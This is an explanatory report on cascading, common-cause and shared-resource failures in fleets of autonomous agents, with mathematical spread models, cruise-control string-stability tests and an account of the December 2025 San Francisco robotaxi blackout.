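# Cascading failures in safety-critical multi-agent systems, and the forensic tools needed before deployment

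## What a cascading failure is and what a forensic tool does

In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and causes other parts to fail, which may bring down still more. The textbook case is a power grid, where a line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload. The same pattern can arise among machines that choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars on one street or drones in the same airspace. A fault in one machine changes what nearby machines sense and how they react, so the machine that crashes may have nothing wrong with it. A forensic tool is a method or record that lets investigators work back from the crash to find where the failure began and how it spread.

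### Agents and coupling

An agent is a vehicle, robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes self-driving vehicles, game-playing programs and voice assistants among its examples. A warehouse robot that picks its own route and a reconnaissance drone that decides where to search next are also agents.

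A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. Two cars from rival companies form one while they are in each other's way at a junction. So do forty robots sharing the aisles of a warehouse, or six military drones dividing up a search area by radio. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents can be linked without exchanging messages. Two programs are linked if they read and write the same file, and physical machines can be linked by sharing a stretch of road.

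Coupling is how strongly and how quickly one agent's behaviour changes another's. A car is tightly coupled to the car one second ahead of it, but barely coupled to one half a kilometre ahead. Warehouse robots are more tightly coupled in a single-lane aisle than on an open floor, and drones are more tightly coupled in close formation than in separate sectors. Coupling therefore varies from hour to hour with crowding, so a fleet that ran safely at half its size may behave differently at full size.

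An automated vehicle that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in its lane or pulling over. Before or after that, it may request remote assistance, meaning help from people at a distance who answer its questions or tell it how to proceed. Both measures make sense for one vehicle, but when many are in trouble at once, the stopped vehicles can block each other and the remote staff may not be able to respond to all of them in time.

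### Three patterns in one fleet

Take an invented fleet of ten delivery robots on a university campus.

The wheel sensor on robot 4 is wearing out, so the robot's estimate of its own position slowly drifts, and it stops halfway across a narrow path. Robot 5 swerves round it and sinks into the grass, robot 6 brakes hard to avoid robot 5, and robot 7 runs into the back of robot 6. This is a cascading failure, in which one fault has put four robots out of action, and robot 4 is the first failing agent.

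On Tuesday the robots start work with a new map that wrongly marks every kerb ramp as a wall. Each robot halts at the first ramp it meets, and by twenty past nine all ten have stopped. This is a common-cause failure, because the map error stopped every robot and no robot affected another.

On Wednesday it rains so hard that all ten robots call for remote assistance in the same minute. Two operators are on duty, and each call takes two minutes. A robot shuts down if it has no answer after five minutes. Two robots get answers after two minutes and two more after four, but the next pair would have to wait six, so the remaining six robots shut down. This is a shared-resource overload, and it happened even though every robot and both operators did what they were supposed to do. The rain affected all ten robots at once, as the bad map did, but no robot would have shut down if five operators had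 been on duty, because the last answer would have come after four minutes.

A passer-by, or a reporter, sees much the same thing on all three days: stationary robots.

Safety engineers have formal definitions for two of the patterns. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element that causes another element to fail, in the same system or a different one. It defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements "resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause". The word "directly" distinguishes the two, and a note in the standard adds that common cause failures are not cascading failures. The standard's elements are parts of vehicles, so treating whole vehicles or robots as elements stretches the definitions slightly.

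Real incidents are likely to mix the patterns. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) notes that a common-cause failure can set off a cascade, and ISO also allows for a cascade being the root of a common-cause failure. On the campus, one of Wednesday's six dead robots might block the narrow path and start a chain of events like Monday's. It therefore makes more sense to classify each link in an incident than to give the whole incident one label.

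The order of events can mislead an investigator trying to tell the three days apart. Monday's failures came one after another, but so did Tuesday's, because the robots reached their first ramps at different times. Location is more helpful, since Monday's robots failed next to each other, each within seconds of its neighbour, while Tuesday's failed wherever there was a ramp, including robots with no other robot in sight. For Wednesday, the useful evidence is in the assistance desk's call log rather than on the robots. The desk received ten requests in one minute and had two people to answer them.

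The strongest test is to change one thing and run the day again, usually in simulation. *CSnake* (2025), a paper on finding cascades by fault injection (deliberately breaking a component to see what follows), defines one fault as a counterfactual cause of another if and only if the second would not occur unless the first did. If robot 4 gets a new wheel sensor, Monday's other three robots finish their rounds. On Tuesday, repairing any single robot doesn't help the other nine, but restoring the old map frees them all. On Wednesday, only more operators, fewer simultaneous calls or a longer wait will help.

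The rule is known to miss causes when either one alone would have been enough. If a fallen branch had also blocked the path on Monday, robot 5 would have swerved with or without robot 4, and the test would identify neither the branch nor robot 4 as a cause. A rerun is also only as accurate as the simulator. If the agents' choices are partly random, a single rerun proves little, so investigators need many reruns and report the result as a frequency.

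### How a team of agents learns to act together

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but often they train a neural network by trial and error to maximize a reward, a number that measures how well the agents performed. For the campus fleet, the reward might add a point for every parcel delivered and subtract many points for every collision. Training several policies together in this way is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL.

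*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the cooperative version. At each step, every agent chooses an action using only its local observations, all of them act at once, and the team receives one joint reward. An individual robot can learn little from a joint reward, because the team can score well even when robot 3 acts badly. Many methods therefore add a critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward a situation and a set of actions will bring. Robot *i* chooses its action *aᵢ* with probability πᵢ(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*), where *oᵢ* is its own observation (or, better, its history of observations). The critic computes *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a₁*, …, *a₁₀*), where *s* is the state of the whole campus and the *a*'s are the actions of all ten robots.

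The critic may use all of that information during training. Once deployed, each robot has only its own sensors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "removed or ignored at execution time". The same text treats this arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant one for cooperative teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, also treats it as dominant and lists autonomous vehicles, swarm robotics and multi-drone systems as settings where it is particularly useful. A given operator may still have trained its fleet differently.

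If an operator trained the robots with a critic, that critic can learn to estimate how one robot's action changes another's prospects, but it is not running when an accident happens. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to trace failures. If the critic scores only situations and not actions, the method fits a substitute afterwards from recorded runs. Investigators therefore need someone to have kept the critic or the recordings.

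### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Reid and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were writing about agents built on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, but a road test of ordinary cars provides numerical evidence for the same point.

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap to the car in front. A line of cars using it is string stable if a small slowdown at the front shrinks as it passes down the line, and string unstable if it can grow. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven car models from the 2018 model year and concluded from more than 1,200 miles of driving that all seven systems were string unstable. They then put seven identical cars in a row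 behind a lead car. A 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged.

If all seven cars enlarged the disturbance by the same proportion, each enlarged it by about 23 per cent. This is a rough calculation, and the real growth may not have been even. A tester watching one car follow another would have seen a dip of 6 mph grow to about 7.4 mph, and few people would fail a car for that.

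Two things limit what we can conclude from this experiment. First, no car was faulty, so there was no first failing agent to find. The cause was how the cars responded to each other, which fits a warning from Reid and colleagues in 2026 that some outcomes have no single point of failure. Second, Gunter and colleagues found the instability by testing cars in pairs. They fitted a mathematical model to each pair and worked out what a longer line would do. Tests on a small number of agents can therefore reveal a danger to the group, provided that the testers consider how the group will behave and have a model good enough to predict it.

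For agents with learned policies, that model is harder to get. Robots that trained together have adapted to how their teammates normally behave, so when one misbehaves, the others receive observations that may be unlike anything in training. Testing the whole group in every situation is also infeasible. If each robot can be in any of 20 situations, a pair has 400 combinations and a fleet of ten has about ten trillion. Most of these don't matter, since robots at opposite ends of a campus barely affect each other, but nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones do. Any test programme will therefore miss some failures, and somebody will have to explain them after they happen.

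### Detecting, tracing and containing

Three jobs follow, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

A runtime monitor watches the system while it operates and raises an alarm or intervenes. It has to work within seconds, often with data from only one agent. The agent that triggers the first alarm may just be the most sensitive one. On Monday, the first alarm might well come from robot 7, because a collision is abrupt, while robot 4's drifting position is still within its normal tolerance. Shefin and colleagues compare this to a row of dominoes in which the first one pushed may fall slowly while one further along falls dramatically.

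Monitors that compare agents with each other can also miss faults that the agents share. ISO gives the example of a system that reports a fault when two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system reports nothing. Likewise, a monitor that looks for a robot behaving differently from the rest would have raised no alarm on Tuesday, when all ten were wrong together. The risk is greatest when all the robots run the same software, since a flaw in it is present in every robot.

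A forensic tool has the slower job of failure attribution, which means identifying which agent, and which of its steps, caused the system to fail. It can take hours and draw on every robot's records. It also relies on assumptions. Shefin and colleagues, for example, assume that each failure starts in a single agent and spreads from there. Their method finds the first agent whose instability crosses a threshold, then checks whether another agent upstream was driving it. Applied to Tuesday, a method of this kind could identify one of the ten robots as the cause when none of them was at fault. Investigators therefore need to establish that a failure is a cascade before they look for where it began.

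Containment means keeping one agent's failure from reaching the others. On the campus, it could be a rule that every robot within thirty metres of an alarm slows to walking pace, or a wider gap between robots on narrow paths. Containment has a big practical advantage over forensics because nobody needs to know where the failure started. But it can backfire if a rule stops too many robots at once and sends them all to the assistance desk together, replacing the cascade with a queue.

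Reid and colleagues class identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls, the infrastructure that both prevention and recovery depend on. If robot 4 did not record its sensor readings on Monday, or its clock was three seconds off from robot 7's, later analysis cannot fully make up for the problem.

### The claim under test

Shefin and colleagues argue that the safety of learned multi-agent systems is inseparable from the ability to explain them, and that people can debug, test and trust these systems only when they can see how the agents depend on one another. As a rule for operators, this means that forensic tools for cascading failures should exist before the systems are deployed in safety-critical settings.

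Accident reports and operating records, including those from robotaxi fleets that stopped together, can show whether cascades happen outside simulators. If most group failures resemble Tuesday's or Wednesday's, a tool designed to find the first failing agent is looking for the wrong thing. Mathematical models can indicate how tightly agents must be coupled for a fault to spread. Fault injection gives a failure a known origin, which accidents almost never have, so researchers can measure how often a tool finds the right agent. That score applies to the system tested, and extending it from a simulated game to a street requires a separate argument.

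The case for forensic tools would be weaker if a patient engineer could find a failure's origin just as well from ordinary logs, or if spending the same money on containment prevented more harm. The main reason to have the tools before deployment is that an operator can improve its analysis after an accident but cannot recover data that its robots never stored.

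## Mathematical models of how one fault spreads

On the invented campus, one worn wheel sensor disabled four robots before the failure stopped spreading. On a wider path it might have stopped at robot 4, and on a more crowded one it might have disabled all ten. Six kinds of mathematical model help predict how far a failure will spread. They differ in what passes from one agent to the next: the failure itself, extra work, bad information, a change of speed, a longer wait for help or the loss of a service that the next agent needs. Researchers built most of them for power lines, computer networks and road traffic, so applying them to robots takes some care.

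### Branching

The branching model ignores how failures spread and only counts them. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure leads to R more on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

An R of 0.5 gives an average total of 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. Because the total rises steeply as R approaches 1, a small error in measuring R there causes a large error in the predicted total. An operator who measures R as 0.9, give or take 0.05, can only predict that the average cascade will involve between about 7 and 20 agents.

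Once R reaches 1, the sum has no finite value, but not every fault brings down the fleet. Suppose R is 1.1 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent rare events. About 82 per cent of initial faults still die out, and the rest grow until they run out of agents. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the result as bimodal, meaning that most cascades are either small or enormous. An operator with this fleet would have a 14 per cent chance of seeing ten faults in a row die out.

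Power companies have enough records to measure R. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at one North American utility. It grouped the outages by time alone. A gap of an hour or more started a new cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. On average, each outage was followed by 0.28 outages in the next generation, and 84 per cent of the cascades ended with the first generation.

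The figure was 0.55 for cascades involving bad weather and 0.13 for the others. A storm may make each failure more likely to cause another, but it can also knock out several lines separately within an hour, and the method counts those outages as spread. Dobson and colleagues warn about this. The error can be large. If the ten campus robots halted one by one on Tuesday, each more than a minute after the last, the method would count nine "children" from ten "parents", an R of 0.9. The true value was zero, because the bad map stopped every robot separately.

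The location of two failures does not always show whether one caused the other. When two lines failed together at the start of an event, they met at a common point in the network 55 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for pairs drawn at random. Dobson and colleagues think a likely explanation is equipment at the shared substation that disconnects both lines after a single fault.

Modeling a mixed fleet takes more than one R. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses a table of how many failures of each type a single failure of a given type causes on average. Suppose a stalled delivery van blocks an average of three robots but no other vans, and a stalled robot blocks an average of 0.4 vans but no other robots. Each stalled van then leads to an average of 1.2 stalled vans two steps later, so the cascade tends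 to grow. A test with only vans or only robots would have found no spread.

A branching model suits a large fleet in which each failure affects a few other agents under similar conditions. The formula assumes that every failure has the same average effect, regardless of earlier failures, and that many healthy agents remain. In a small fleet, it can predict more failures than there are robots. For some values of R, it would predict 100 failures in a fleet of ten.

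### Load redistribution

When one of six drones searching an area crashes, the other five have to cover its sector, and the extra work may cause them to fail too.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, gave each part of a network a capacity in proportion to its normal load:

C = (1 + α)L,

where L is the load, C is the capacity and α is the spare margin. A part fails when its load exceeds its capacity, its load moves elsewhere, and the calculation repeats until nothing more fails.

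In the simplest case, five agents each have a capacity of 100, and when one fails, the others share its work equally. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other four take on 20 more and survive, running at exactly 100. If each carries 82, the survivors' load rises to 102.5 and they all fail. An inspector who checked any one agent beforehand would probably have considered its 18 per cent spare capacity sufficient.

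With equal sharing, N agents survive one loss if each carries no more than (N − 1)/N of its capacity. That is 80 per cent for five agents and 95 per cent for twenty, so a larger team can safely run closer to its limit. To survive two losses at once, each of the five agents could carry only 60 per cent. Equal sharing is the most favourable assumption. If only the two nearest drones can reach the lost drone's sector, each must take on half of its load, and the safe level falls to about 66 per cent.

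In Motter and Lai's simulations, every pair of points in the network exchanged one unit along the shortest route, so load was not shared equally. A point's load was the number of these routes passing through it. They built networks of about 5,000 points, a few of which had very many links. When each point could carry 20 per cent more than its normal load, removing a single heavily loaded point shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every point had twice the capacity it normally needed, the largest connected part still shrank by more than 20 per cent. Removing a point at random usually did little, because most points carried little traffic. In a network where every point had three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5 per cent spare capacity.

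In a warehouse, the model's points would be junctions rather than robots, and the dangerous layout would be one that sends most routes through the same crossing. The percentages shouldn't be carried over, because Motter and Lai's model assumes that loads follow shortest routes, which electricity does not, and because its overloaded points fail for good, whereas robots can wait or slow down.

*Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) connects this model to branching. The average number of failures that one failure induces, μ, depends on the load the failed part was carrying, and the chance that it induces none is e^(−μ). If μ is 0.5 for a lightly loaded robot and 2 for a heavily loaded one, the chance that nothing else fails is 61 per cent for the first and 14 per cent for the second. A fleet therefore has no single R. Investigators need to know each agent's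 load when it failed, because agents that failed from overload may have no defect to find.

### Thresholds

Some agents fail only when enough of their neighbours have failed. For example, a drone might correct its position by comparing it with the positions that nearby drones report. If it has ten neighbours, it can probably tolerate one bad report, but several together might pull it off course.

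Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied a threshold rule for fads and social movements as well as engineering failures. An agent with *k* neighbours fails permanently once at least a share φ of them has failed. If φ is 0.18, an agent with five neighbours fails when one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. An agent with six neighbours can lose one (about 17 per cent) and fails at the second. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail (φ ≤ 1/*k*), and stable otherwise.

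One failure can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that runs through it. On a random network, that happens when

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of agents with *k* neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such an agent is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of onward links from a vulnerable agent that a failure has just reached, which is R again. If every agent has five neighbours and φ is 0.18, all of them are vulnerable and R is 4. If every agent has six, none is vulnerable and R is 0. One extra neighbour each makes the difference between a fleet that collapses and one that a single failure cannot harm.

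Real fleets mix vulnerable agents, which fail when one neighbour fails, with stable agents, which fail only when several do. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 agents with about six neighbours each on average. In 1,000 trials, each starting with one failure, the whole network failed once, and the failures in the other trials stayed small. Most agents had too many neighbours for one failure to bring them down, so nearly every initial failure stopped where it started. But a thin cluster of vulnerable agents still ran through the network. If the initial failure hit that cluster, or an agent next to it, the whole cluster failed. Stable agents then had several failed neighbours at once, and they failed too. The initial failure that caused this was no bigger than the others, and nothing about it could have warned an observer beforehand.

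This is how a network can be robust to most shocks but fragile to a few. It also limits what an operator can learn from a record with no collapses. If one fault in 1,000 brings down the fleet, an operator who tests 1,000 random faults still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no collapse.

Adding links can make large cascades less likely here, whereas in a disease model it helps an infection spread. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives φ < 1/z as the approximate condition for large cascades, so each additional neighbour dilutes the influence of the others. An operator could therefore make a drone fleet more resistant to one bad drone by having each drone listen to more of the others. However, as the network gets denser, the rare cascades that still spread become larger.

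Watts also found that the usual source of a large cascade depends on how dense the network is. In a sparse network, the best-connected agents start a disproportionate share of large cascades. In a dense network, agents with an average number of connections start most of them because there are more such agents. Investigators who always examine the best-connected drone first would often start with the wrong one.

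### String stability in lines of vehicles

When a vehicle in a line changes speed, the vehicles behind it do too. The gain, g, is the size of one vehicle's speed disturbance divided by that of the vehicle in front, so after n vehicles the original disturbance is multiplied by gⁿ. Over 20 vehicles, a gain of 1.05 increases the disturbance to about 2.65 times its original size, while a gain of 0.95 reduces it to about a third. Gain depends on how quickly the speed oscillates, so a line is string stable only if g is at most 1 at every frequency.

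*Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) gives an example of a stable line of vehicles. The lead vehicle's speed varied by 0.2 metres per second, and the speeds of the three behind it varied by 0.107, 0.061 and 0.037. The average gain, the ratio of each vehicle's variation to that of the vehicle ahead, was 0.57.

The stability of a line of cars depends heavily on how quickly each car reacts compared with how closely it follows. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of adaptive cruise control (ACC), gives a simple stability condition for a car that adjusts its speed according to the gap ahead. The car's time gap must be at least twice its relaxation time, which is roughly the time it takes to correct its speed. A car following 1.5 seconds behind would have to correct within 0.75 seconds.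 In one track test the review describes, five ACC cars from four manufacturers took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond. Response time is not quite the same as relaxation time, but the cars were clearly slow.

The road tests by Gunter and colleagues, in which a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph along a line of seven cars, allow a more exact check. They modelled each car's acceleration as

k₁(s − η − tₕv) + k₂Δv,

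where s is the gap to the car in front, η is the gap at standstill, tₕ is the time gap the car tries to keep, v is its speed and Δv is how much faster the car in front is going. The constants k₁ and k₂ express how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. Putting this formula into Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition, and leaving out the sensor delay, gives

k₁tₕ² + 2k₂tₕ ≥ 2.

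For the sedan in the seven-car line, the left side is 0.59 at the closest following setting and 0.74 at the longest, both far below 2. Gunter and colleagues included the delay and found all seven models unstable at both settings, although for most the disturbance grew more slowly at the longer one. In simulated lines of identical cars, one SUV at its closest setting had problems in any line of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback had none in lines of up to 15.

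The prediction from pairs of cars was in the right direction but underestimated the slowdown. In the simulation of the seven-car line, the last car slowed from 50 mph to about 33. In the real line, the last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the driver had to take over.

Other field tests mostly gave similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues report that ten ACC cars on a Hungarian proving ground were also string unstable. When seven cars drove almost 500 kilometres together on public roads, lines of more than three or four became so unstable that they risked collisions. *openACC* (2020), a public database covering 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial ACC, also raises doubts about string stability. Some of these cars are now old, but the 2025 review still concludes that the systems on sale are not string stable, and attributes this to manufacturers putting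 a smooth ride first.

A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 luxury electric car failed the string stability test but damped some disturbances in simulated lines of moderate length. It is also unclear whether human drivers do better than adaptive cruise control (ACC). Korbmacher and colleagues describe 22 human drivers on a circular track who produced a traffic jam with no apparent cause, but *Energy-based Assessment and Driving Behavior of ACC Systems and Humans Inside Platoons* (2023) reports stable human drivers and unstable ACC in its own data.

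One response is to accept the amplification and limit the length of the line. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) does this to keep gaps small, and uses simulated lines of 30 vehicles to find where the amplification reaches physical limits. The gain per car gives a rough limit on length. Suppose the lead car brakes at 1 metre per second squared and no car can brake harder than 8. With a gain of 1.05, the 43rd follower would be the first that needed to brake harder than it could. With a gain of 1.23, about what Gunter and colleagues' line showed, it would be the 11th.

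The model applies to anything that moves in single file, including truck convoys and warehouse robots in a narrow aisle. It describes small disturbances around a steady speed, so it is of little use for analyzing an emergency stop.

### Queues at a shared service

Suppose 50 remote helpers can each handle two requests a minute, or 100 in total. If 150 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute and reaches 1,000 after 20 minutes. A vehicle joining at that point waits ten minutes. If arrivals then drop to a normal 90 a minute, the queue shrinks by ten a minute, and this shared-resource overload ends after another 100 minutes.

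It stops being temporary if waiting vehicles get in the way of others. Let each waiting vehicle block another one every 20 minutes on average, which creates 0.05 new requests a minute. With Q vehicles waiting, the queue now changes each minute by

arrivals + 0.05Q − 100.

During the surge of 150 requests a minute, the queue reaches about 1,720 after 20 minutes instead of 1,000. When ordinary arrivals fall back to 90 a minute, the waiting vehicles add another 86, so the total is 176 and the queue keeps growing. The operator would need at least 88 helpers to stop the growth, although 50 were enough before the surge. In practice, the queue stops growing once every vehicle is blocked.

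The tipping point is a queue of 200 vehicles, which generates 200 × 0.05 = 10 new requests a minute and uses up the helpers' spare capacity. The surge reaches this point in less than four minutes. If it ends sooner, the queue drains by itself. In branching terms, each vehicle in a queue of 200 waits two minutes and causes 0.1 further requests, so R is 0.1. That is enough to raise the load from 90 requests a minute to 90/(1 − 0.1) = 100, the helpers' full capacity. R also rises with the wait, so the cascade gets stronger as the desk falls further behind.

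Computer engineers know a related problem, in which customers who get no answer ask again. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Customers wait nine seconds before retrying, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full ten minutes after the load returned to normal. With about 100 requests waiting, each takes ten seconds, so customers give up just before their answer arrives and send another request. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the same loop, in which congestion causes retries that sustain it.

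Alvaro and colleagues point out that an ordinary queue without retries cannot get stuck this way, because it empties whenever arrivals stay below capacity. In their example, cutting new requests to 8 a second brought a quick recovery. A stuck queue is hard to diagnose because the surge that caused it may be long over when investigators look, and the load will seem normal.

Requests for remote assistance often arrive together, as they did when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a backlog for robotaxis. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a design in which even a single vehicle sends a batch of requests. A computer simulates several things that might happen to the vehicle next, and different helpers respond to each one in advance. Daw and colleagues therefore choose the number of staff from the probability that demand will exceed capacity, not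 from the average workload. If 25 helpers are busy on average, the number busy typically varies by about 5 either way when requests come singly at random, and a standard queueing formula puts the variation at about 12 when they come in tens.

### Networks that depend on each other

Robots may need a radio network to navigate, while the network's relays are mounted on robots or share their power supply. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each point needs a partner in the other. A point works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some points from one network cuts others off, their partners fail, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more points fail.

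A single random network holds together if its points have more than one link on average, but two interdependent networks each need an average of about 2.46. If the average is four links, a single network breaks up after losing 75 per cent of its points at random, while an interdependent pair collapses after losing 39 per cent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network shrinks gradually towards zero, whereas an interdependent pair drops abruptly. With four links on average, Buldyrev and colleagues' formula gives about 31 per cent of the points still working just before the pair collapses. These results are for very large networks, and the threshold would be less sharp in a fleet of a few dozen robots.

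### Couplings that nobody wrote down

Each of these models needs a value for its R, margin, threshold or gain. Engineers chose the equivalent numbers for a cruise control system, and outsiders could estimate them from a few hours of driving. Nobody chooses these numbers for a learned policy. Training sets the connection strengths in a neural network, which together determine how one robot reacts to another. A robot may ignore a stopped neighbour on open ground but brake hard for the same neighbour in a doorway, even though no line of code mentions doorways.

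Even when people design every connection in a system, a map of those connections can be a poor guide to how failures spread. Power engineers know where all their lines run, yet *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) traces outages through a graph that differs from the map of those lines. A map of which robots can see or message each other may be an equally poor guide to which ones can make each other fail.

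An average R hides how much R varies between situations. Suppose R is 0.2 when the campus is quiet and 1.4 in the crush between lectures, and a tenth of all faults occur during the crush. The average is 0.32, which suggests a typical cascade of one or two robots, but a single fault during the crush could stop most of the fleet.

Researchers can estimate the couplings in a learned team from its critic or from recorded runs, but only for situations like those in the data, which may include few or no broken teammates. The operator also has to repeat the estimate after every retraining, because the new policy may react differently even if it delivers parcels just as well.

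## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

On each of three evenings between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens of driverless taxis, perhaps hundreds, stopped in the streets of one city. The incidents looked similar but had different causes, and some of the evidence from each is still missing. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is the best documented, because state regulators and city supervisors questioned the operator about it for months.

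### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for an answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days after the blackout, describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked well enough in smaller outages.

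On 20 December a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The timeline below combines three accounts. Waymo (2026) is the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the police, fire department and emergency managers. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit, includes the mayor's text messages.

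| Time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities are losing power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
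| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | The city sends firefighters to a fire off Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the units | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire truck | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them in | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
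| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars were in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of the kind the CPUC counts, which last two minutes or more and in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the cars manually in the rest. The count includes cars waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge, so it does not show how many cars were stuck at dark signals. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help.

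Some later reports seem to have misinterpreted these numbers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) probably mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, since that is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, whereas SFCTA gives 63 as the minimum number of manual retrievals. SFCTA's reading fits better, since 4 per cent of 1,593 is 64. The number of blocked intersections could be lower than 63, because Waymo's retrievals include cars that were parked out of the way, or much higher, because a car that blocked an intersection for half an hour and then drove off needed no retrieval.

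The figure Waymo emphasises has a similar weakness. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company has not said how long they waited first. If all 1,593 long stops had been at dark signals, there would have been one long stop for every four or five crossings. The true ratio is lower, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate it.

The city's records are also incomplete. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents with a known location, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved more than one automated vehicle, and in seven of them Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency considers this a serious undercount because its staff were busy keeping services running. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

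### Too few helpers, or no connection

According to Waymo, too many cars sent confirmation requests at once, and its staff could not keep up. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company disclosed that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, CBS News reported. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to the Cyprus Mail, or about 36 for each helper. Even if all 70 had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had a dozen cars to look after.

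CBS News also reported that the 5G mobile network failed and that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised the possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* within days of the blackout. His other two guesses were that the cars rejected the advice they received, and that the software that sorts and assigns requests was so poor that delays grew beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

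How to classify the incident depends on which account is correct. If Waymo is right, this was a shared-resource overload, and more helpers would have got the cars moving. Even seven hundred helpers would have made no difference if the network failed, because that would make it a common-cause failure.

Most of the evidence favours the queue. A car without a connection cannot send a request, yet Waymo saw requests surge. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, which suggests that answers were getting through, although some of those cars may have been waiting for traffic rather than an answer. The same shortage also affected Waymo's telephone hotline. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing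 that the surge in remote assistance had slowed the hotline.

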